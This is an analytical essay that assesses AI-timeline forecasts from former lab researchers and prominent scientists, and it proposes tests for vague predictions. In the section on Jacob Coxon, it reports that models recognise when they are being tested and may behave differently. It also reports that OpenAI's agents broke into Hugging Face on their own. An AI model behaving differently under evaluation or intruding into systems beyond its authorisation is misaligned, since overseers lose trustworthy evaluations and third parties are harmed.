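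To convict Saunders of lying under oath about his forecast, a prosecutor would have to prove that in 2024 he did not really think AGI was plausible within three years. Its failure to arrive by September 2027 would not prove that. Someone who privately put the chance at 2% could have called it "plausible" without risking conviction. The oath, like a sacrifice, is evidence only of sincerity, and there was already little reason to doubt Saunders's sincerity, since he had resigned over much the same worry.

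Senator Josh Hawley told the witnesses that they lacked the executives' vested interest in painting a rosy picture. That's true, but Saunders wanted Congress to require outside testing and protect whistleblowers, and an early date for AGI makes both seem more urgent. However, he also said that if AGI didn't take three years it would take five or ten, and that the country needed guardrails in any case. His argument doesn't depend on the three-year figure, so he had little reason either to exaggerate it or to work it out carefully.

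### Ba's farewell post

Ba announced on X on 10 February 2026 that he was leaving xAI. Hindustan Times' *Jimmy Ba says bye to xAI* reproduces the post, in which he wrote, "Recursive self improvement loops likely go live in the next 12mo." He also predicted "an age of 100x productivity with the right tools" and said 2026 would probably be the most consequential year for the future of the species. He thanked Musk, praised his colleagues, promised to remain a friend of the team and said it was time to reassess the big picture.

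Ba had better access than Saunders in one respect, because he was still at xAI when he wrote. He was one of the company's 12 founders. He had done his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton and taught computer science at the University of Toronto.

xAI was a poor place to observe the frontier of automated research. Ba was the sixth founder to leave, a day after Tony Wu. Arroyo (2026), in *xAI co-founders Jimmy Ba, Tony Wu join exodus from Musk's AI startup*, described a company spending cash quickly on data centres, chips and staff. She added that its recent purchase by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, could ease the cash shortage. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk was hiring aggressively and had hired two people away from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. According to DoNews' *xAI*, a Chinese list of headlines, all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left by the end of that month, and in May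 he dissolved xAI as a separate company and renamed it SpaceXAI.

Self-improvement loops depend on AI that is very good at writing code, and xAI was still hiring people to work on that. If Ba expected the loops to start at Anthropic or OpenAI, he was probably judging those companies from outside. There was plenty of public evidence. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, describes how coding systems released by those two companies in late 2025 rapidly changed the way Silicon Valley's engineers worked. It also reports that many leading researchers shared the expectation Ba had stated three months earlier, that AI would soon improve itself with little or no human help.

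Ba warned of nothing, criticised nobody and mentioned no sacrifice, so he doesn't fit the common image of a departing insider who has seen something alarming and gives up money to warn the public. Someone bound by a non-disparagement clause could have published every word of his post. SpaceX had paid for xAI with its own shares and planned to sell stock to the public later that year, so if Ba still held a founder's stake, enthusiasm about AI could only help him.

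Ba also had a strong reason to stay if he expected the loops to start at xAI, because they might be the most important event in the company's history. Perhaps he expected them elsewhere, or was tired, or already had all the money he wanted. He may not have had much choice, since Musk told staff that month that some people suited the early stage of a venture better than the later ones. His departure therefore adds almost no credibility to his forecast.

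Neither Ba nor Wu disclosed what he would do next, according to The Tech Portal's *xAI co-founders exit in mass wave* (2026). This matters because the prediction was commercially useful to anyone starting a company. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) describes Recursive Superintelligence, which former leaders of several AI labs founded to build self-improving AI. Investors valued it at $4.65 billion when it had fewer than 30 employees and no released product. Ba may not have planned to start a company, but a researcher with his reputation who believed in self-improving AI could probably have raised a lot of money for one.

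### Writing a test for a vague forecast

A test has to specify a date, what must exist by then and who decides whether it does. What it specifies should not have existed already when the speaker made the claim. This rules out recursive self-improvement in its loosest sense, which was already happening when Ba posted.

It helps to write two tests, a loose one for the weakest claim the speaker could reasonably have meant and a strict one for the strongest. If the prediction passes the strict test, he was right whatever he meant. If it fails even the loose test, he was wrong. If it passes only the loose test, he deserves only a little credit, because he chose words that allowed the easier reading.

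Saunders's definition leaves several questions open for anyone testing his claim. OpenAI doesn't specify whether "most" means most jobs, most tasks or most of what employers pay for. In an economy with 60 manual workers and 40 office workers, where each office worker earns twice as much as each manual worker, an AI that outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual ones can do 40% of the jobs but 57% of the work as measured by pay. The tester also has to decide whether the AI must beat an average worker or an excellent one, and whether a secret system inside a lab counts. I would count it because Saunders said "built" and not "released", though outsiders might not learn of it until later.

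| Claim | Test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders, loose | By 17 September 2027, examiners who don't know who did the work prefer an AI system's to an experienced employee's on most of a broad sample of week-long office assignments | Open |
| Saunders, strict | By the same date, one system can do most jobs, including manual ones, for six months with no more supervision than a person needs | Not met, and very unlikely because it requires capable robots |
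| Ba, loose | By 10 February 2027, a frontier lab reports that its models lead at least a fifth of the research and development on new models, with humans supervising | Met in September 2026, on Anthropic's own figures |
| Ba, strict | By the same date, an AI system builds a successor better than itself at AI research, without humans choosing the experiments, and the successor does the same again | Not met: no company had announced this by September 2026 |

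A weakness of the loose test of Ba's claim is that I chose the threshold of one fifth after Anthropic had reported a figure of 26%. A threshold of one half would have left the question open. Ideally, someone would have set the threshold on the day Ba posted.

 

His wording supports both readings. Engineers say that software "goes live" when it enters regular use, which fits the loose test. His talk of the most consequential year in the history of a species sounds more like the strict one. Few forecasters would expect the strict test to be met in time. Most of the methods that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in November 2026 put a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2027 or later, and only one gave a date as early as February.

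The loose version of Saunders's claim is more likely to come true. The same group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That is a harder condition than Saunders's, though its deadline is three and a half months later. A reader who thinks the group is much too optimistic could still find Saunders's three-year timeline plausible.

Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who testified alongside Saunders, would object to testing for human-level intelligence at all. She told the senators that she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have it, and preferred to ask how well a system does particular tasks. The loose test partly addresses her objection, because examiners would compare particular pieces of work. But somebody still has to choose which pieces to compare, and a different sample could give a different result.

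We will also learn different amounts about Saunders and Ba from whether their predictions come true. Suppose Saunders gave AGI a 10% chance by September 2027 and a sceptic gave it 1%. If AGI arrives by then, the odds that Saunders was the better forecaster rise tenfold. If it doesn't, they fall by only about 9% (0.90 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.91), so a miss should hardly count against him. Saunders made only one forecast, and it would take about 20 independent misses like this to favour the sceptic by seven to one.

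Ba took a bigger risk by writing "likely". If that means 70%, and a sceptic said 10%, a failed prediction would multiply the odds in Ba's favour by 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third. That would count against him if he had defined what he was predicting. Because he didn't, he can cite Anthropic's 26% to argue that he was right, while his critics can answer that humans were supervising it.

### Sharma's letter

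Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026, the day before Ba's post, and published his resignation letter on X. He had joined in 2023 and led the Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* lists the work Sharma described in the letter, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and research on why models flatter their users. He was well placed to comment on what Anthropic's models could do.

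The passages that the press quoted contain no such claim. The most famous is "The world is in peril", but Sharma wrote that the danger came "not just from AI, or bioweapons, but from a whole series of interconnected crises". The closest he came to a forecast, as quoted by The American Bazaar, was that "we appear to be approaching a threshold where our wisdom must grow" in step with "our capacity to affect the world". He was referring to humanity's capacity, and he named no AI system, task or date. Business Today (2026) took him to mean that technical capacity was outstripping moral foresight. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't give a prediction that can be tested.

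He also complained that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions at Anthropic. He worked there and may well be right, but his complaint is not evidence of how soon AI will be able to do anything.

The letter drew more than a million views, and journalists mostly treated it as either a warning or a joke. Elliott, reporting for the radio station LBC, called Sharma an "AI safety boss" who had quit to write poetry, and noted that he was leaving a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Readers could easily infer that the new model had frightened him, although none of the quoted passages mentions it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* made fun of the four footnotes and the closing poem. The mockery was unkind, but "vaguepost" is a fair description in that the letter doesn't say when any particular capability would arrive.

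## Senior scientists who left and disagree: Hinton, LeCun, Sutskever and Karpathy

If working inside a large AI company showed people how close the next big advance was, those who had done it should roughly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy are a good test of this. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Sutskever and Karpathy co-founded OpenAI with others. Sutskever was its chief scientist, and Karpathy led the team behind Tesla's self-driving software. The dates Hinton and LeCun have given are surprisingly close to each other, although the press usually presents Hinton as alarmed and LeCun as sceptical.

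| | Left | Estimate | What would arrive | Works now at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Google, 2023 | 5 to 20 years (May 2023) | AI more intelligent than people | University of Toronto, emeritus |
| LeCun | Meta, 2025 | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer (October 2024) | Human-level AI, but not from language models alone | AMI Labs, his own company |
| Sutskever | OpenAI, 2024 | 5 to 20 years (November 2025) | AI that learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | Safe Superintelligence (SSI), his own company |
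| Karpathy | OpenAI, 2024 | About 10 years (October 2025) | Agents that could do an employee's job | Anthropic, since May 2026 |

A date around 2034 would fit all four estimates. Hinton and Sutskever gave the same range, though Hinton did so two and a half years earlier. The four disagree much more about which methods will work, and since late 2025 some of them have also come to disagree about how fast AI is progressing.

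### Hinton's warnings

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his start-up. He gave up his posts there in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a Korean news report. He wrote at the time that he wanted to discuss those risks without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He didn't claim to have seen a secret system.

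Hinton had thought that AI would take 30 to 50 years or longer to become more intelligent than people. In May 2023 he cut that to between five and 20 years, "without much confidence". His main reason was a comparison with the brain. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the language models of the time had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person. He concluded that neural networks might have a better way of learning than brains do. Copies of a model can also learn different things and share them directly, whereas people have to explain things to one another.

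Anyone with a GPT-4 subscription could have made this argument. Hinton was also impressed that PaLM, a Google model, could explain why jokes were funny, but Google had published that result a year before he left. His job gave him little evidence that wasn't public, though his long career helped him interpret it.

On 16 September 2026, Hinton briefed members of Congress at the Capitol. The meeting was closed, unlike the hearing at which William Saunders testified under oath (Fourlis, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). When someone asked Hinton afterwards how long lawmakers had to act, he replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

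His answer is a deadline for legislation, which can fall years before the capability the laws are meant to deal with. If superintelligence were four years away and governments needed three years to pass laws, hire inspectors and negotiate with other countries, they would have one year to start. But SBS reported in its headline that he had warned people would lose control of AI within about a year unless they built safeguards. Readers of that headline could easily think he had forecast superintelligence for 2027.

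Hinton mostly reported what others thought about when superintelligence might arrive. He said predictions had come down from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers were now saying "only a few years". He also said that AI was already designing better AI and called this recursive self-improvement, which is true under the loose definition of that term.

Hinton was more careful in print. Later that month he co-wrote a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, they warned that a year's worth of advances could one day take weeks, but called such an explosion far from certain. Shortages of computing power, slow training runs, diminishing returns or parts of research that resist automation could prevent it. The paper may understate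 Hinton's own worry, because a paper with many authors tends towards what they can all accept, but it is still a better guide to the evidence than a remark to reporters in a corridor.

Hinton has a smaller commercial interest in his predictions than the other three. But he would gain influence if people believed him, and he wants governments to slow AI down, so he has a reason to prefer early dates. He was an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models. If he still holds those shares, the slowdown he asks for could cost him money.

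### The radiology forecast

Hinton's best-known forecast with a deadline turned out badly. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, while he was working for Google, he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

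The technology did advance quickly. In 2017 Stanford researchers reported that their model had outperformed four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. But most of these products do one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke, and they often do worse on images from hospitals whose scans weren't in their training data.

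American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. A medical student who took Hinton's advice would have avoided one of the best-paid specialties in medicine during a shortage.

Part of the explanation is that, besides reading images, radiologists talk to other doctors, supervise scans, perform procedures and teach. At hospitals in Vancouver, they spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images, according to one study. Even if AI had taken over all the image reading, hospitals would still have needed 64% as many radiologists for the same number of scans. If quicker readings led doctors to order 56% more scans, hospitals would have needed as many radiologists as before (0.64 × 1.56 ≈ 1).

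Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a real concession, but it describes his 2016 statement a little generously, because telling hospitals to stop training radiologists makes sense only if AI will do all or nearly all of the job. His fallback estimate of ten years also ran out in autumn 2026.

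Hinton was an expert in AI but not in radiology, so he could see how fast the software was improving but not how little of a radiologist's job it covered. Former AI staff who forecast that AI will do all AI research know that work firsthand, so they are less likely to repeat his mistake. But they can still make it if they see AI writing nearly all of a lab's code and assume it will soon do the rest of the research.

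### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun led Meta's fundamental AI research for years before he left at the end of 2025. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he went to build "world models" at his own company because he considers large language models (LLMs) a dead end.

LeCun argues that text contains too little of what a person knows about the physical world. Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese article, gives his figures. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with visual information reaching the brain at about two megabytes a second, or roughly 115 terabytes in total. The child has therefore taken in more data than the model, nearly all of it about how objects and people behave.

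The calculation shows that vision supplies a lot of data, but it doesn't establish that intelligence requires it. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, since one second in a bedroom looks almost the same as the next. Children born blind also grow up to reason well, and AI companies can train models on video as well as text.

LeCun's alternative to LLMs is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes how he contrasted the two in a lecture in Paris. An LLM learns by predicting the next piece of text, while JEPA builds an internal representation of its surroundings. When training on video, for example, it hides part of a clip, converts the visible and hidden parts into short lists of numbers, and learns to predict the hidden part's list from the visible part's. Because it doesn't have to predict every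 pixel, it can ignore the exact position of each leaf on a tree and focus on where a car is going.

His record matters because he has made unusually definite claims about what LLMs can't do.

| LeCun's claim | Made | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | 2022 | Failed: GPT-4 handled such questions in 2023 |
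| Small errors build up, so an LLM's long answers almost always go wrong | 2023 | Failed as stated |
| LLMs can retrieve answers but can't invent solutions to new problems | 2025 | Looks wrong for mathematics |
| Within three to five years, nobody sensible will use LLMs as the main part of an AI system | January 2025 | Open until 2028 to 2030 |
| AI still lacks the physical skills of a child or a cat | Repeatedly | Has held so far |

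The second claim rests on arithmetic. If an LLM has a 1% chance of making a mistake with each token, its chance of completing a 500-token answer without one is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. But this assumes that every mistake is permanent. If the model corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, its chance of success rises to about 95%. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models do check and revise their work, though not always well, and models now complete tasks that need many thousands of tokens.

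Evidence from the past year goes against the third claim. In November 2026, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Reports disagreed about whether the proof was established. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, wrote on 23 November that mathematicians were still examining it, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026) called the hypothesis unsolved two days later. thezvi, in *AI #196*, treated it as proved and reported that Anthropic had shortened a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even the smaller result that Outlook India reported, that Claude had improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, would count as solving a new problem.

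LeCun can reply that Claude is more than an LLM, because Anthropic also trains it by trial and error, in addition to text prediction, and gives it software tools. That's a reasonable distinction, and he has usually criticized making LLMs bigger without adding anything else. But he needs to say in advance which additions would make a system more than an LLM, because otherwise he can explain away any success.

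When Elon Musk greeted the announcement as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that there was still no level-5 self-driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). One reader objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, which is more or less LeCun's own argument about the four-year-old. Another noted that self-driving taxis already carry paying passengers.

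LeCun's point about physical tasks is the part of his case that has held up best, and it counts against claims that AI can do everything people can. But it is little help in predicting how soon AI will automate AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. An AI that could do all of a lab's research would change the world even if it couldn't do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

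LeCun also has a company to fund. It sells an alternative to LLMs, so it is much more attractive to investors who believe LLMs are a dead end. He is quick to suspect others' motives. In Paris he accused his opponents of wrapping themselves in ethics and having an enormous superiority complex, and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him calling Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded". But his own interest doesn't explain where his view came from, because he was already saying most of this while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on LLMs.

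### Sutskever and the limits of scale

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, and founded SSI the following month. He gave his range of five to 20 years on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese article, summarises his history of the field, in which he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said more data and computing power would still bring progress, but would hardly repeat the leaps of the previous decade without new ideas.

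His main reason was that models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. He described a model that fixes a bug in a program but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. Yet the same models do extremely well on difficult tests.

Sutskever explained the mismatch by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first. This is a good answer to Saunders, who relied on OpenAI's gold medal in a programming competition.

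Sutskever and Hinton, who supervised his doctorate, are partly responding to the same facts. Hinton was impressed by how much knowledge a model holds for its size, while Sutskever worries about how much text it needs to acquire that knowledge. A person reading eight hours a day for 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words, so it would take roughly 4,000 such people to read the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 trained on. Both observations can be true, because a system that learns inefficiently can still become very capable if it trains on all the available text. Nobody yet knows whether that is enough to make it good at research.

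SSI gives Sutskever a large stake in the answer. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) put its value at about $32 billion in July 2026, when it had no product and had never given a public demonstration. A small company can't outspend OpenAI or Anthropic, so investors have reason to back it only if new ideas matter more than size. A range of five to 20 years also suits SSI, because it is soon enough to attract funding but distant enough to excuse having nothing to sell. He may still believe this, since he gave up one of the best jobs in the field to pursue it.

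Sutskever may have become more optimistic in 2026. That July, Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI and give it about ten times as much computing power. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up, which is consistent with his earlier view that ideas should come before size. Exame reported that Nvidia invested only after getting rare access to SSI's secret research. Nvidia's decision is less encouraging than a neutral judge's would be, because Nvidia sells the chips. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors.

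Globes also reported rumours that SSI has a model that keeps learning as it reads by changing its weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. Current models lose new information when a conversation ends unless someone gives it to them again. If the rumours are true, SSI has removed one of the main differences between how models and people learn. Sutskever stayed silent, so outsiders couldn't tell whether he still thought five years was the minimum.

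### Karpathy's change of mind

Karpathy left OpenAI in February 2024 and founded Eureka Labs, an education company. On 17 October 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, would need about a decade to become as useful as an employee. He said they couldn't yet use a computer well enough or remember what someone had taught them. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) quotes him calling the industry's claims "slop".

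He also drew on his five years at Tesla. He said an impressive demonstration of a self-driving car takes little time, but each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. Agents need this reliability for long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98%. If each nine takes two years, an agent that is 90% reliable at each step may look nearly ready but be four years from being dependable.

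Within weeks Karpathy had changed how he worked. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% of it to agents in December. He thought Claude and OpenAI's Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. By March 2026 he hardly wrote code himself, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

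Karpathy's reversal is good evidence that coding agents had improved, because he had to contradict what he had just said in public. It is weaker evidence about AGI. In January he still warned that agents made subtle conceptual errors, built on wrong assumptions and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. One kind of work, coding, was changing much faster than he expected. That is a reason to doubt his ten-year estimate for AGI, but it doesn't show what the estimate should be instead.

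Karpathy changed his mind while using products that anyone could buy, five months before he joined Anthropic. Buntz (2026), in *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*, describes his job there as building a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the large training runs that give a model its basic abilities. Geo News' *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1 trillion. He presumably holds shares, so he now has both money and professional pride at stake in whether AI can speed up AI research.

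In October 2026 he estimated that only about 5,000 people could use the strongest systems inside the labs. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* gives his other rough figures: 20 million people use leading models professionally, one to two billion use free chatbots, and six billion have barely touched the technology. He said advanced AI could now do in weeks what had taken some of the most experienced professionals years, and that a small group was feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

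He is probably right that people disagree about AI partly because they have used different versions of it. But this argument is also convenient for anyone inside a lab, because it lets them discount every sceptic outside, and nobody outside can check it. He was himself an outside sceptic in October 2025, and a better public product changed his mind. He also conceded in 2026 that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit. To assess his claim that years of work now take weeks, readers would need to know which work he means, how often the agents failed and who checked the results. He acknowledged that checking is a problem, noting that mathematicians might need a long time to go through 722 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematics.

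### What their disagreement follows

Inside access explains little of the disagreement. Hinton changed his mind in 2023 largely because of a competitor's public model, and Karpathy changed his because of tools that any programmer could install. LeCun, formerly of Meta, thinks that LLMs are a dead end, while Alexandr Wang, Meta's current chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving". Recent access may still help people predict the next few months of progress. Hinton is a poor test of that because he had left Google more than three years before he spoke to Congress.

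Their training doesn't clearly explain their differences either. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto after his doctorate, and Sutskever and Jimmy Ba were both Hinton's doctoral students. Ba expected self-improvement loops within a year, while Sutskever had predicted three months earlier that something harder would take five to 20 years. Their later work may have influenced their views more. Karpathy spent five years working on self-driving cars and expected agents to improve just as slowly. LeCun has long worked on computer vision, and he judges AI by whether it understands what it sees.

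Differences in definition explain more of the disagreement. LeCun's standard is an AI that understands the physical world as well as a child does, Sutskever's is one that learns as efficiently as a person, and Karpathy's, in 2025, was one that works like a dependable employee. Hinton already calls the current use of AI in AI research recursive self-improvement. A lab could automate most of its research in 2027 without meeting LeCun's or Sutskever's standard, so their scepticism is weaker evidence against early automation of research than it sounds.

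The views of LeCun, Sutskever and Karpathy closely match their interests. LeCun and Sutskever run companies built on new ideas and say that new ideas are necessary, while Karpathy works at Anthropic and sees AI progress as a vertical curve. But LeCun held his view before he had a company to promote, and Karpathy came round to agents before Anthropic hired him. People choose employers and found companies partly because of what they already believe, so a match between belief and interest doesn't show which came first. The order is harder to establish for Sutskever, who was known for championing scale at OpenAI and made his fullest public case for new ideas after he had a company that needed them.

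## The resignations of September 2026: Jacob Coxon and Josh Engels

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Few people outside the company had heard of him at the time. In a thread on X, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A day later, the thread had more than 115 million views, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

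International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes most of the thread, which mixes all four kinds of statement departing staff tend to make.

| What Coxon wrote | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI has advanced in hacking, in research and in acquiring resources, and "progress is not slowing" | Observation | Partly his work, partly public events |
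| AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Report of colleagues' beliefs | Private conversations |
| Many at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have | Report of colleagues' beliefs | Working at both companies |
| AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and to transform any field overnight | Forecast | Extrapolation |
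| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | His view of what risks are acceptable |

The line about extinction spread furthest. It describes what other people think could happen, but readers can easily mistake it for Coxon's own forecast because it includes a date. Somebody who believes that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030 may put the chance at 2% or at 50%. Coxon's own forecast has no date beyond "soon", and "hack anything" is too sweeping to test, because a single computer that AI couldn't hack would make it false.

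His most useful observation came in the interview with Mills, when he said that models now recognise when someone is testing them, and that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He saw this himself in existing systems. It makes other claims about capability harder to check, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

### From "soon" to the end of 2027

Coxon became more specific in interviews. He told the Wall Street Journal that the world was on track for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". On CNN he called recursive self-improvement a very real possibility in the near future, according to TVN24's Polish report *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje. "Zaistnieje ryzyko, że wszyscy możemy wyginąć"*. The report doesn't quote him giving a year.

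Some accounts credit him with saying that RSI could come as soon as next year. The closest first-hand source is an interview he gave to the news agency AFP outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, which The Standard published as *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). In it, he accused Anthropic of planning to start RSI as early as 2027 and said it should refuse. This is a claim about a company's plans, and companies often fail to do what they plan.

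His own forecast in the same interview was more conditional. He said RSI could compress decades of research into months and, if people didn't understand the AI, lead to "potentially highly dangerous, highly advanced AI systems by the end of 2027". Suppose he thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would start RSI in time, a 50% chance that RSI would then speed up research that much, and a 60% chance that nobody would understand the resulting AI. The chance of all three would be only 15%. These numbers are invented, but someone who believed them could honestly have made this forecast.

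"Out of control" also needs a definition. On a loose reading, things were out of control before Coxon spoke, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, in his words "entirely of their own accord". His statement is a forecast only on a strict reading, where people cannot stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes.

### What he could see

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and stayed four months. Most of his three years of experience was therefore at OpenAI, and he had little time to learn what people across Anthropic thought.

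One episode roughly shows how far ahead an insider can see. In late 2023 he got early access to Q*, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and marvelled as it worked through a tricky crossword. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so he was nine months to a year ahead of the public. If he had a similar lead in September 2026, he knew roughly what the public will be using by the summer of 2027. But RSI in the strict sense probably depends on models that nobody had trained when he left.

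Coxon's work on pretraining also gave him a better view of how fast a model's basic abilities were growing than of whether people would keep control of a superhuman system. Will DePue, a former colleague, said that Coxon was "building the brain" and that someone else then trained it how to behave. Keeping control depends heavily on that later training and on monitoring, which other teams handled.

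He has almost no forecasting record to judge, because he had barely posted online before he resigned. He told his interviewer that AI had improved at mathematics much faster than he anticipated while he was working on it. He was too cautious in that case, which suggests that knowing more about the next model didn't make him a good forecaster.

In his favour, he resembles the reluctant talker described earlier, whose warnings count for more because they are rare. DePue remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. When a friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it could endanger the world, he stayed. He told Mills that he had changed his mind because models were getting harder to monitor as they improved, while the companies were under pressure to win. He could observe the monitoring problem from inside, but outsiders can learn about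 the pressure from the business news.

He knew about the danger he describes long before he had any access. He had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how AI might escape human control, while he was at school. His work may have later persuaded him that this would happen soon.

Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private. That is a fair description of his thread, which gave outsiders no new test results to examine. They can assess his forecast only from public evidence and their trust in his judgement.

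### Two months before vesting

Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest. Coxon could have waited until November, taken the shares and posted the same thread. Someone who thought dangerous AI was 20 years away would have had little reason to give up the shares to leave two months earlier, so his timing is slightly better evidence of what he expected, and when, than most sacrifices are.

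There are other explanations. He may simply have found the work unbearable. International Business Times quotes him as saying, "I thought I can't be part of this anymore." He at first meant only to leave, and later decided that a public resignation could be useful. Anthropic was also reportedly hoping to sell shares to the public as early as mid-October, so a warning in September would reach investors before they bought.

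He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, as he disclosed in the same interview. The thread gives little reason to suspect that he wanted to damage Anthropic because it was OpenAI's rival. He was harder on OpenAI's staff than on Anthropic's, and he suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would presumably lower the value of OpenAI's shares too.

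At Stanford University on 9 November, a professor asked him why he hadn't given up the shares. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," he replied, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. People mocked him online, and within days he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, which he didn't name. If he keeps the promise, he will have no personal stake in OpenAI, though groups he supports will have benefited from its success. The exchange was embarrassing, but someone carefully managing his image would have had a better answer ready. It is better evidence of how generous he is than of whether AI will be out of control by the end of 2027.

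At Stanford he also said that he wasn't sure leaving had been right and that he might go back to a lab. That makes the resignation look less final than it did in September, but he had still lost the shares.

He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This is his most credible admission, because it weakens his own case. He feared that Anthropic would compromise safety later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his Wall Street Journal interview, adds that he found Anthropic's safety work sincere but thought no company could build AGI responsibly unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

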